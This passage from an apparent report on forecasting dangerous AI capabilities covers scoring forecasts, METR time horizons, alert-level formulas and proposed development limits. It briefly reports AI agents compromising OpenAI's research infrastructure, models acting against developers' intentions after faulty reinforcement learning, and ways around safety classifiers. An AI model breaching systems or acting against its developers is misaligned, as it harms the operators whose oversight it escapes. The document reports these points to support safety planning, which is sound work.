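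The jump in results has not yet led to a similar jump in practical effects. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but he expected people who understood the ideas to find valuable uses for them. The most obvious way for mathematics to cause harm is by breaking the codes that protect data. According to Willison, Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens in late July using Mythos Preview to find cryptographic weaknesses. A criminal gang or a government could afford that, so in this field the remaining obstacle may be turning a mathematical weakness into a working attack.

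### When test scores overstate the effect

In cyber security and mathematics, outcomes exceeded what most people would have inferred from earlier results. Inferring too much from earlier results is also common, and the best evidence of this comes from inside the AI companies.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 estimates of how often its agents complete tasks for its own researchers without human help.

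| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise since March does not measure capability alone. If researchers began delegating harder work as the agents improved, the figures understate the progress.

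Human help made a large difference. OpenAI's September report found that, over about half a year, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs a little help is still useful to a researcher, but would be much less useful to a novice who couldn't tell when to intervene.

These rates look low beside METR's estimate that the best models succeed half the time on tasks about a working week long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) measured this gap by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons and comparing them with horizons calculated from data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, an estimated frontier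 horizon of 26.7 hours was 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Naam concludes that forecasts based on such charts are badly wrong and that the gap is growing.

OpenAI's two bands allow a rough check. The table shows the result of placing each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fitting the type of curve METR uses through the two points.

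| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% reliability | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% reliability | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 80% reliability, this agrees with Naam about both the level and the slow growth. At 50%, it differs from METR's 40 hours by a factor of about 18, and growth is not much slower than in METR's tests. The 80% figures are less trustworthy than the 50% figures because they come from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the two bands. Naam's critics raised the related problem of impossible tasks. If nobody could complete 15% of the requests, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

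METR had explained much of the difference before Naam wrote. Its tasks are self-contained and automatically checked, and they assume little background. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, but someone who knows the project might need far less time. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. On this reading, a 40-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do work that would ordinarily take an OpenAI researcher 40 hours.

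Background knowledge alone could account for a large part of the gap. When METR tested a small set of its own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times. If OpenAI's estimates of human effort refer to researchers who know their own projects, Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 fall to roughly two to eight. The rest of the gap could come from vague instructions, shared systems and goals that are hard to check.

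Naam's criticism still applies to the way many people read the chart. Anyone who took a one-week horizon to mean that AI could do a researcher's work for a week would be far off. METR explains why the two measures differ, but a forecaster interested in real work needs the one that describes it.

Whether the gap damages a forecast depends on whether it stays constant. METR's 2025 paper found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. If real work lags behind the tests by a constant factor of 33 to 41, it is a little over five doublings behind, or about a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling, and a forecaster could add that delay. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam argues, the delay will grow too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist mentioned in Newsroom America's account of METR's latest update, was not surprised that models fall short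 on open-ended tasks and thinks that fully understanding this will take much more work.

The right level of reliability also depends on the danger. An 80% standard suits a company that wants to leave agents unattended. A hacker who can try again for a few dollars may be content with 10%, which is one reason the three successes in ten on AISI's range are worrying. Someone releasing a pathogen may get only one attempt, and would need every stage to work the first time.

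### What scores, trials and incidents can establish

A low score can rule a danger out for now, under the conditions described earlier. A high score is stronger evidence of danger when the test covers the stage that currently stops attackers. For example, completing a cyber range with patched machines and working antivirus software is stronger evidence than answering questions about hacking, because the model has to get past the obstacles that a real network would present. Even then, the score doesn't measure how well the intended victims would respond.

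When a person has to carry out the work, only a trial with people can measure the model's contribution. The cheapest way to use such a trial is to calibrate a test. Testers could run the virology questions and the laboratory trial on the same model, then repeat both with a newer model a year or two later. Comparing the two pairs of results would give a first estimate of how many additional points on the test correspond to one more novice in a hundred completing the workflow. A single trial cannot provide this estimate, and the 2025 trial had too few successes for testers to learn much about how test scores relate to completion rates.

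Incidents test every factor at once, including attackers' motives and defenders' mistakes, but they provide evidence only after the harm has begun. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The incident established that the agents' skills worked on an AI developer's real systems with its defences in place, which no score on a simulated network could have established.

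The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence. Ten years without an attack are compatible with a true rate of up to three a decade, by the same arithmetic as for a model that fails every attempt at a test. Incident counts can show within months whether a new model has affected frequent, limited harms such as break-ins. Catastrophes are too rare for this, so a developer has to act on test scores and trials of harmless stand-ins, both of which can overstate or understate the danger.

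## Checking how earlier forecasts turned out

Developers who must act before any harm occurs need to know how far earlier forecasts missed, and in which direction.

### How to score a forecast

The forecaster first sets a question, a date and a source that will settle the answer, then records a probability or an interval. Many public predictions skip this first step. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to turn this into a checkable prediction. Without one, two judges could disagree about whether Anthropic was right, one citing the theorems that models proved in 2026 and the other citing the models' poor judgement of philosophical arguments.

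For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score,

(p − x)²,

where p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *AI and Biological Risk* quotes a forecasting platform that in 2025 gave a 69% chance of METR reporting a time horizon of eight hours or more by August 2026. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February, so the forecast scored 0.096. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

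Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

For an interval, a common score is

width + (2 / α) × miss,

where α is the probability that the forecaster left outside the interval, and the miss is how far outside it the outcome fell. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 60% interval of 15 to 40 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. It is 1.4 doublings wide, so an outcome of exactly 40 hours would score 1.4. A bolder interval of 20 to 30 hours would be only 0.6 doublings wide but would miss by 0.4, for a worse score of 2.7.

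It also helps to score a simple rule, such as "the trend continues", on the same question. *AI and Biological Risk* projected that the trend since 2024 would reach eight hours around April 2026. Someone who gave 85% based on that projection would have scored 0.02 and beaten the platform. But one question isn't enough to show which forecaster is better, since events with a 69% probability should fail to happen about three times in ten.

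### Testing a method on the past

A backtest checks a forecasting method without waiting for new outcomes. The tester gives the method only the data from before some past date and compares its forecasts with what followed. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six methods this way on 38 models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups.

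Some methods predicted test scores directly from release date or training compute. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, then used an S-curve to convert it to a test score. This measure was either a statistical summary of other benchmarks or an Elo rating, which is calculated from people's votes on which of two answers is better. The table shows the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

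| Intermediate measure | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Summary of benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Choosing the method with the lowest error in such a table makes that method look more accurate than it is. Suppose all six methods had a true typical error of 12 points, and chance independently moved each measured error by about 3 points. The best of the six would show an error of about 8 points, close to the 8.2 of the best method in the table. Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, release date with Elo ratings, partly because nearly all leading models had public ratings. Their test periods were also short, some only two months, while their real forecasts extended about eleven months ahead.

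Revised data can also make a forecasting method look more accurate than it was. METR's January 2026 update lowered its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4, which made the trend steeper. Using the new figures to backtest a forecast from early 2025 would therefore give it a better trend than any forecaster had at the time.

### How trend forecasts did

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026, so hindsight could not affect their predictions. The forecasts included scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software faults, and Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

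| Test | Forecast for the best agents | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench | 66% | 76.5%, with ten attempts per problem |

The SWE-bench result comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). The Cybench result is Anthropic's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten attempts, so the comparison is loose. The forecast was somewhat too high for programming and probably too low for hacking. Underestimating hacking ability is the more worrying error for safety.

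Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that a simple agent with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench, 55% on Cybench and 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research where 1 matches a human expert. Published record scores can't be used to check these forecasts, because scores depend heavily on the agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench, while the best public agent solved 62%. A fair check would require running the same simple agent with newer models.

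Their best forecast was that agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. Progress was uneven, though, since Claude Opus 4.6 had scored no higher than Opus 4.5.

METR's seven-month doubling time did worse. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR warned that recent progress might be a better guide than the longer record, and that the 2024–25 trend alone would bring forward the date when AI could complete month-long tasks by about two and a half years. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's evidence for a recent doubling time of three to five months came from only six data points. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a horizon of about an hour, and compares the seven-month trend with a four-month one.

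| Model | Seven-month trend | Four-month trend | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.3 hours | 4.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6.1 hours | 24 hours | about 40 hours |

The measurements for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 use METR's original tasks, and the other two use later suites. The seven-month forecast was too low every time, and the error grew from a factor of 1.4 to more than six, as one would expect from a slope that was too shallow. But the evidence against it was weak in 2025, because both of that year's forecasts in the table fell within METR's 95% intervals. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours.

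The four-month trend did much better, but choosing it in March 2025 would have meant trusting six data points rather than six years of data. Even its forecast for 2026 was too low, though it was close if Astra's week-long tasks really take people 20 hours.

Some forecasts are hard to check because they reach the limit of reliable measurement. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted a 16-hour horizon from a curve that explained 97.7% of the variation among 14 earlier models. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not have distinguished a forecast that was slightly too low from one that was far too low.

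### How experts did

The worst miss in this record was in biology. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most did not expect it before 2030. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, the model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, which is probably enough to match a top team.

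An error of about five years matters because the same forecasters thought that reaching the score would be dangerous. The biologists' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if the score was reached, and the superforecasters' rose from 0.38% to 0.7%. They thought this higher risk was far off, but the score was only months away. The test was new, so they had no long series of scores to extend. The laboratory trial showed that the score alone did not mean that novices could do the work.

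A more recent forecast also underestimated the pace of progress. In early May 2026, superforecasters expected METR's longest 80% time horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of the year, according to gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End* (2026). Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos hits 3 hour METR horizon* reports that Mythos Preview reached three hours and six minutes that same month, and refers readers to the Forecasting Research Institute for the survey data. Mythos Preview had appeared in April, so the forecasters had underestimated a model that already existed. However, the result only just reached their range, and 80% horizons are imprecise.

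In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind commissioned professional forecasters to predict when AI models would reach dangerous levels of performance on the team's own tests. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the skill. The later dates have not arrived, and checking the earlier forecasts would require running the same tests on newer models.

Individual forecasters who follow AI closely have erred in both directions. At the start of 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought an eight-hour horizon was plausible by that summer. When GPT-5's horizon turned out to be a little over two hours, ryan_greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and forecast a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years.

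Progress then sped up. The horizon rose from a revised 214 minutes for GPT-5 to 40 hours for Astra in 392 days, which is 3.5 doublings at 112 days each. If Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, the doubling time would be 158 days, and the August forecast would look accurate.

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached half of that, and it solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. In March, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September and doubled every 3.6 months, the longest horizon would be about 85 hours at the end of December. The January median was therefore too low, and the March revision may prove somewhat too high.

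### The record of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence. They made enough numerical predictions for others to check, which is rare. They regarded 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

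The grade depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. The result for time horizons also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the scenario's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the original chart's line, which contained an error.

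By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. Some of the rise may be because the new grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss.

Naam judges the scenario much more harshly by comparing it with work inside AI companies. The scenario's time horizons at 80% reliability were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. As with METR's own chart, much of this gap may reflect the difference between self-contained tests and everyday work, and the scenario matched test results far more closely.

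The forecasters moved their dates earlier during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. In November, the team moved its dates earlier again in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic.

That assessment exposed a large error in their model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply a factor of 1.7, and they could not establish why the model was wrong. The error would be smaller if overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of METR's range, because AI's contribution would then be a factor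 of about 1.2.

### Trends against experts

A fair comparison needs a trend forecast and a human forecast for the same question. The table has four such pairs.

| Question | Human forecast | Trend forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88%, a survey's median | 87% | 81% |
| GPT-5's time horizon, August 2025 | Perhaps 8 hours, ryan_greenblatt's fast case | 1.6 or 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
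| Opus 4.6's time horizon, February 2026 | 7.9 hours, the average in an informal Twitter poll | 7.0 to 9.6 hours | About 12 hours |
| Longest time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours, Cotra's median | 22, 45 or 122 hours | About 40 hours by September |

The trend forecast was clearly better than the human one only for GPT-5, where the human figure was a possibility and not a best guess. For SWE-bench and Opus 4.6, the human and trend forecasts were off by almost the same amount, probably because the people were using the same charts. The three trends in the last row are based on METR's three doubling times. They differ from one another by more than Cotra's forecast differs from the outcome so far, so choosing the right trend took as much judgement as forecasting without one.

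The virology forecast is the best argument for preferring trends, since people who forecast without one were off by years. But there would have been very little data for a trend in virology scores. Where a long data series exists, it seems sensible to start from the recent trend and depart from it only for a specific reason. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt had such a reason, the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, but still forecast too early a date.

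### Which way the errors lean

Forecasts that missed on programming benchmarks in 2025 mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. Forecasts for 2026 have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, as have some long-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra's 2020 forecast of artificial general intelligence, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. Forecasters also underestimated revenue more than benchmark scores. Respondents to the survey that predicted 88% on SWE-bench expected the leading AI companies' combined revenue to be only about half of what it turned out to be.

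A developer might conclude that dangerous abilities usually arrive sooner than people expect. The evidence for this is thinner than the number of forecasts suggests, because many of them concern the same few models and METR's chart. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With twelve forecasts and an assumed correlation of 0.7, that comes to about 1.4. One unexpectedly strong year could therefore make nearly every forecaster look too cautious, and one weak year could do the reverse.

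### Did anyone name a jump before it happened?

The prediction that came closest to succeeding was that AI would speed up AI research. In its original 2025 paper, METR predicted that this research would be substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours, and both seem to have happened in 2026. *AI 2027* also gave dates. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's effect on the pace of progress is now five months ahead of the scenario, even though benchmarks ran behind it. But METR gave no probability for its prediction, and by the time it reported such a fast speed-up, the scenario's own forecasters had come to think one very unlikely.

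*AI 2027* also described an AI in late 2025 that could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. Nobody can score this forecast reliably, because the main laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025.

In March 2026, Cotra raised the idea that AI agents could split up long software projects. This also implied that the time horizon would start growing faster than exponentially at about that point. The time horizon rose from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours for Astra in September, or one doubling every four months. That shows no sign of faster-than-exponential growth, though both measurements are too uncertain to rule it out.

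None of these forecasts gave a date for the burst of solved mathematical problems in 2026 or for the first model to complete AISI's 32-step cyberattack.

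## Setting a safety margin and deciding when to act

A developer that starts building safeguards only when a model crosses the capability threshold will finish them too late. The alert level therefore has to leave room for growth before the next test, growth while the company builds the safeguards, and error in the test itself. For a measure that grows exponentially,

alert level = H / (2^((i + s) / d) × e),

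where H is the threshold, i is the time between tests, s is the time the safeguards need, d is the doubling time and e is the factor by which a test may understate ability. The testing interval counts in full because a model can score just under the alert level, and nobody will look again until the next test.

### A 40-hour threshold

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, the company tests every three months, and its safeguards take six months to build. The company sets e to 2.3, the size of the shared timing error that ErnestScribbler considered for METR's tasks. The testing interval and building time add up to nine months. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 2.5 doublings, or growth by a factor of 5.7. The alert level is then 40 / (5.7 × 2.3), or about 3 hours. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

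| Assumption | Growth to allow for | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | 5.7 times | 3.1 hours |
| Every 7 months | 2.4 times | 7.1 hours |
| Every 1.8 months | 32 times | 33 minutes |
| 3.6 months, with monthly tests | 3.8 times | 4.5 hours |
| 3.6 months, with safeguards built in advance | 1.8 times | 9.8 hours |

Building the safeguards in advance raises the alert level far more than testing more often does.

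METR's measurements allow a rough check of the first two rows. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4.8 hours, would have set off the 3-hour alert in November 2025, nine months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a horizon of about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 would have set off the 7-hour alert in February 2026, six months before OpenAI warned about the unreleased Astra, so the safeguards would have been ready just in time. The 7-hour level was based on a doubling time that was much too long. Without the error factor, the level would have been 16 hours, and Opus 4.6, at about 12, would not have set off the alert.

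An unnoticed speedup is more harmful. Epoch AI found that the growth rate of the best score on its index nearly doubled in 2024, so forecasters have to take the possibility seriously. Suppose the company has set its alert at 3.1 hours, the doubling time has dropped to 1.8 months, and a model has just scored slightly below the alert. If the score is accurate, models reach 40 hours in 6.7 months. The company discovers the problem at the three-month test and finishes its safeguards at month nine, so it has no protection for more than two months. If the test understated the model's ability by the full factor of 2.3, the gap is four and a half months.

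Setting the alert at 33 minutes would cover this case, but if progress continued at the ordinary pace, the company would begin its safeguards about 22 months before it needed them. Recalculating the doubling time after every test is less burdensome, though one noisy test may not be enough to detect the change in pace. Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve, which is a reason to raise e above 2.3 for the newest models.

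### Allowing for incomplete elicitation

The error factor covers errors in measuring what the model did in the test. Users may also get more out of the model than the testers did. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 commentary on one of Anthropic's releases, notes that users have much more time than outside evaluators and will have techniques that do not yet exist. If such techniques could double the horizon, the alert level falls from 3.1 hours to 1.5.

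A factor of two may be too small. Raising the token limit increased the 80% horizon on AISI's cyber tasks sevenfold. Dividing by seven instead would put the alert at 26 minutes. It seems better to run the test with the larger token budget and keep a smaller factor for methods not yet invented. Pimpale and colleagues likewise forecast low- and high-elicitation agents separately.

Measurement errors can go in either direction and partly cancel, but incomplete elicitation always makes the model look weaker than it is, so the forecaster should apply the full correction factor for it.

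### False alarms and missed crossings

The alert level tells a developer when to begin preparing. Whether to take a costly step depends on what the step costs and how much harm it would prevent. Let C be the cost of acting, M the expected harm if the model is past the threshold and the developer does nothing, and r the share of that harm the action would prevent. Acting is worthwhile when the probability p of a crossing satisfies

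p > C / (r × M).

Suppose a set of safeguards costs $100 million, including lost sales, and would prevent half the harm from a missed crossing. A missed crossing carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion, so the expected harm, M, is $5 billion. The developer should act if the probability of a crossing is above 4%.

This is why "we cannot rule it out" can be a sensible reason to act. In the earlier example, the tester began with a 20% suspicion that the model was dangerous. That probability fell to 1% if the model failed the easy test and to nearly 10% if it failed the hard test. With a break-even probability of 4%, going without the safeguards would be justified only if the model failed the easy test.

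More expensive steps need stronger evidence. If holding the model back for six months costs $2 billion and prevents 80% of the harm, the break-even probability is 50%. A single forecast can therefore justify building safeguards without justifying a halt. Other industries also set more than one risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues describe British nuclear rules under which a yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

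The estimate of M is the least reliable number in the calculation, because there is no record of such disasters to average. The break-even probability also depends on who bears the harm. If the company would bear only a tenth of it, the company's break-even probability for the safeguards rises from 4% to 40%, although the danger to the public is the same. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. That decision involves weighing harms against benefits, choosing how much to spend on reducing risk, and deciding how cautious to be about uncertain estimates, none of which is a purely technical question.

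### Testing intervals in company policies

The first company policies measured the interval between tests in effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, used a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, used a sixfold increase or three months of finetuning progress.

Testing models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, rather than on fixed dates, keeps the tests in step with progress. If progress doubles in speed, the tests come twice as often. But someone has to convert better algorithms and reinforcement learning into an equivalent amount of compute, and errors in that conversion change the interval between tests without anyone noticing.

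Anthropic also built in a margin by aiming to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would appear. Under the power law that Whitfill and colleagues fitted, a sixfold increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by a factor of 2.3. For a 40-hour threshold, the warning would have come at about 18 hours, compared with 3 in the calculation above. If a model's effective compute had grown by the full fourfold interval before its next test, the remaining margin would have lasted about two months at the seven-month doubling time of that period, and one month at the 2026 pace. That was enough time to finish testing but not to build much, so Anthropic relied on a promise to pause training if its safeguards were not ready.

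Later policies give developers more discretion. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval to six months, and version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.2 in six months. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework uses easy-to-run automated tests with preset indicator scores rather than a fixed multiple of compute. A model that reaches one of these scores may get a more thorough investigation. Google DeepMind's framework has "early warning" tests with alert thresholds. The indicator scores and alert thresholds are both alert levels in the sense used here, but an outsider can't check whether they leave enough time without knowing how long each company's safeguards take to build.

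### What European law asks for

The European Union comes closest to requiring the whole calculation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, which reduces their paperwork.

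The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks signatories to define tiers of risk and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and forecasts made with other companies. Signatories have to justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. A template that METR (2025) based mainly on the Code has a separate section for these estimates.

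The *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that signatories must also build a safety margin into the tiers. The Code's reasons for the margin match the terms of the formula fairly well. They include improvements in a model after its assessment, incomplete elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Another reason, that people may get round the safeguards, is not in the formula. The Code also calls for lighter tests between the full ones, at points the company chooses, such as a date or an amount of compute.

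None of these requirements sets a specific number. A signatory could comply by forecasting a threshold crossing "between 2027 and 2032" and giving honest reasons, but nobody could use a range that wide to decide when to start work. The Code may become most useful for forecasting later, when regulators can compare several years of these estimates with what happened.

### Claude Opus 4

The best-documented case of a developer acting before it knew whether a model had crossed a threshold is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into levels, and every earlier model had needed only the second level. The third level was for models that crossed the threshold for helping novices make weapons of mass destruction.

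Three months earlier, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need the third level. It had been working on the safeguards for some time, and in January it had published research on their main component, classifiers that block dangerous exchanges.

In one test of Opus 4, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%. The second score is about 2.5 times the first, half the fivefold increase that Anthropic treated as the sign of significant extra risk. But even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold increase, so falling short of fivefold was less reassuring than it looked. Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly rule out the threshold, and it applied the third safety level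 without having established that the model needed it.

The safeguards were meant to prevent both misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Classifiers monitored conversations and blocked help with these weapons, and Anthropic paid outsiders who found ways around the classifiers. Anthropic also required a second person's approval for some kinds of access and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day, stayed at the second level.

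Anthropic described the step as precautionary and provisional. It said it also wanted to run the safeguards early so that it could improve them and reduce their side effects. These were fairly small in the January research, where the classifiers raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%.

This may have been a false alarm, since novices with AI in the mid-2025 laboratory trial completed the full workflow no more often than those without it. The decision still looks right, because the break-even probability for such low-burden safeguards is low and Anthropic did not have the trial result in May. The case also shows how a deadline can affect the safeguards themselves. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

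### Limits on development

Opus 4 needed safeguards that Anthropic could add to a finished model. In late 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the more drastic step of agreeing on limits to how fast or how far companies develop their models.

Pachocki proposed in November that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

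The alert calculation can also give a rough safety margin. OpenAI's loss falls by a roughly constant amount each year, so the margin is added to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.70, near which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, and that testing and safeguards again take nine months. At the recent decline of 0.156 a year, preparation should begin at 0.70 + 0.117, or about 0.82. GPT-6.2 Astra is already past that point, at 0.761. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, preparation could wait until about 0.72. Whether OpenAI is months late or still has time therefore depends almost entirely on whether the trend break is real and lasting.

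Any limit on a single measure gives companies a reason to improve their models in ways that the measure misses. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Companies would then put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A loss limit could therefore slow progress but make each step more dangerous.

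Ivanov estimates that open-weight models would keep improving at about half the usual pace even if loss stopped falling. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that further training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. These models could then build smarter systems without breaking the proposed perplexity limit.

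Larsen and colleagues also show how easily a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter "Z" gives zero probability to every token containing it. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so the model's loss on ordinary text would be infinite, even though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick at once, but they would have more trouble with a new tokenizer or a change in the training goal that has a legitimate purpose.

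A limit can itself create a threshold effect. Suppose an index rises by 30 points a year and a limit holds it still for one year. If researchers keep finding better methods at half the usual rate, 15 points of unused progress will have built up by the time the limit ends. Models could gain those points within weeks, so the limit would have delayed progress by only six months. Testers would also face a jump that the earlier trend did not predict. Larsen and colleagues suggest limiting algorithmic progress as well, or lifting the limit gradually.

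They still support Pachocki's proposal. They think AI development should slow down now, so it matters little to them that nobody knows what level of loss is dangerous. Someone who wants a limit to take effect only near a real danger has much more reason to worry about this uncertainty.

One remedy is to set limits on several measures at once. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies would then find it harder to shift their effort to something that isn't measured. But if each of three measures had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, halting development when any one crossed its limit would carry a 14% chance of a false halt. Requiring two of the three to cross their limits would cut this to 0.7%, but would miss a danger that shows up in only one.

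Another remedy is to limit inputs. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting the compute a company spends on making models more capable, including both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Doubtful activities would count as capabilities work, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than exempting one that speeds up progress. This is a reasonable response to the problem of effort moving elsewhere, though a company could still make better use of its remaining compute.

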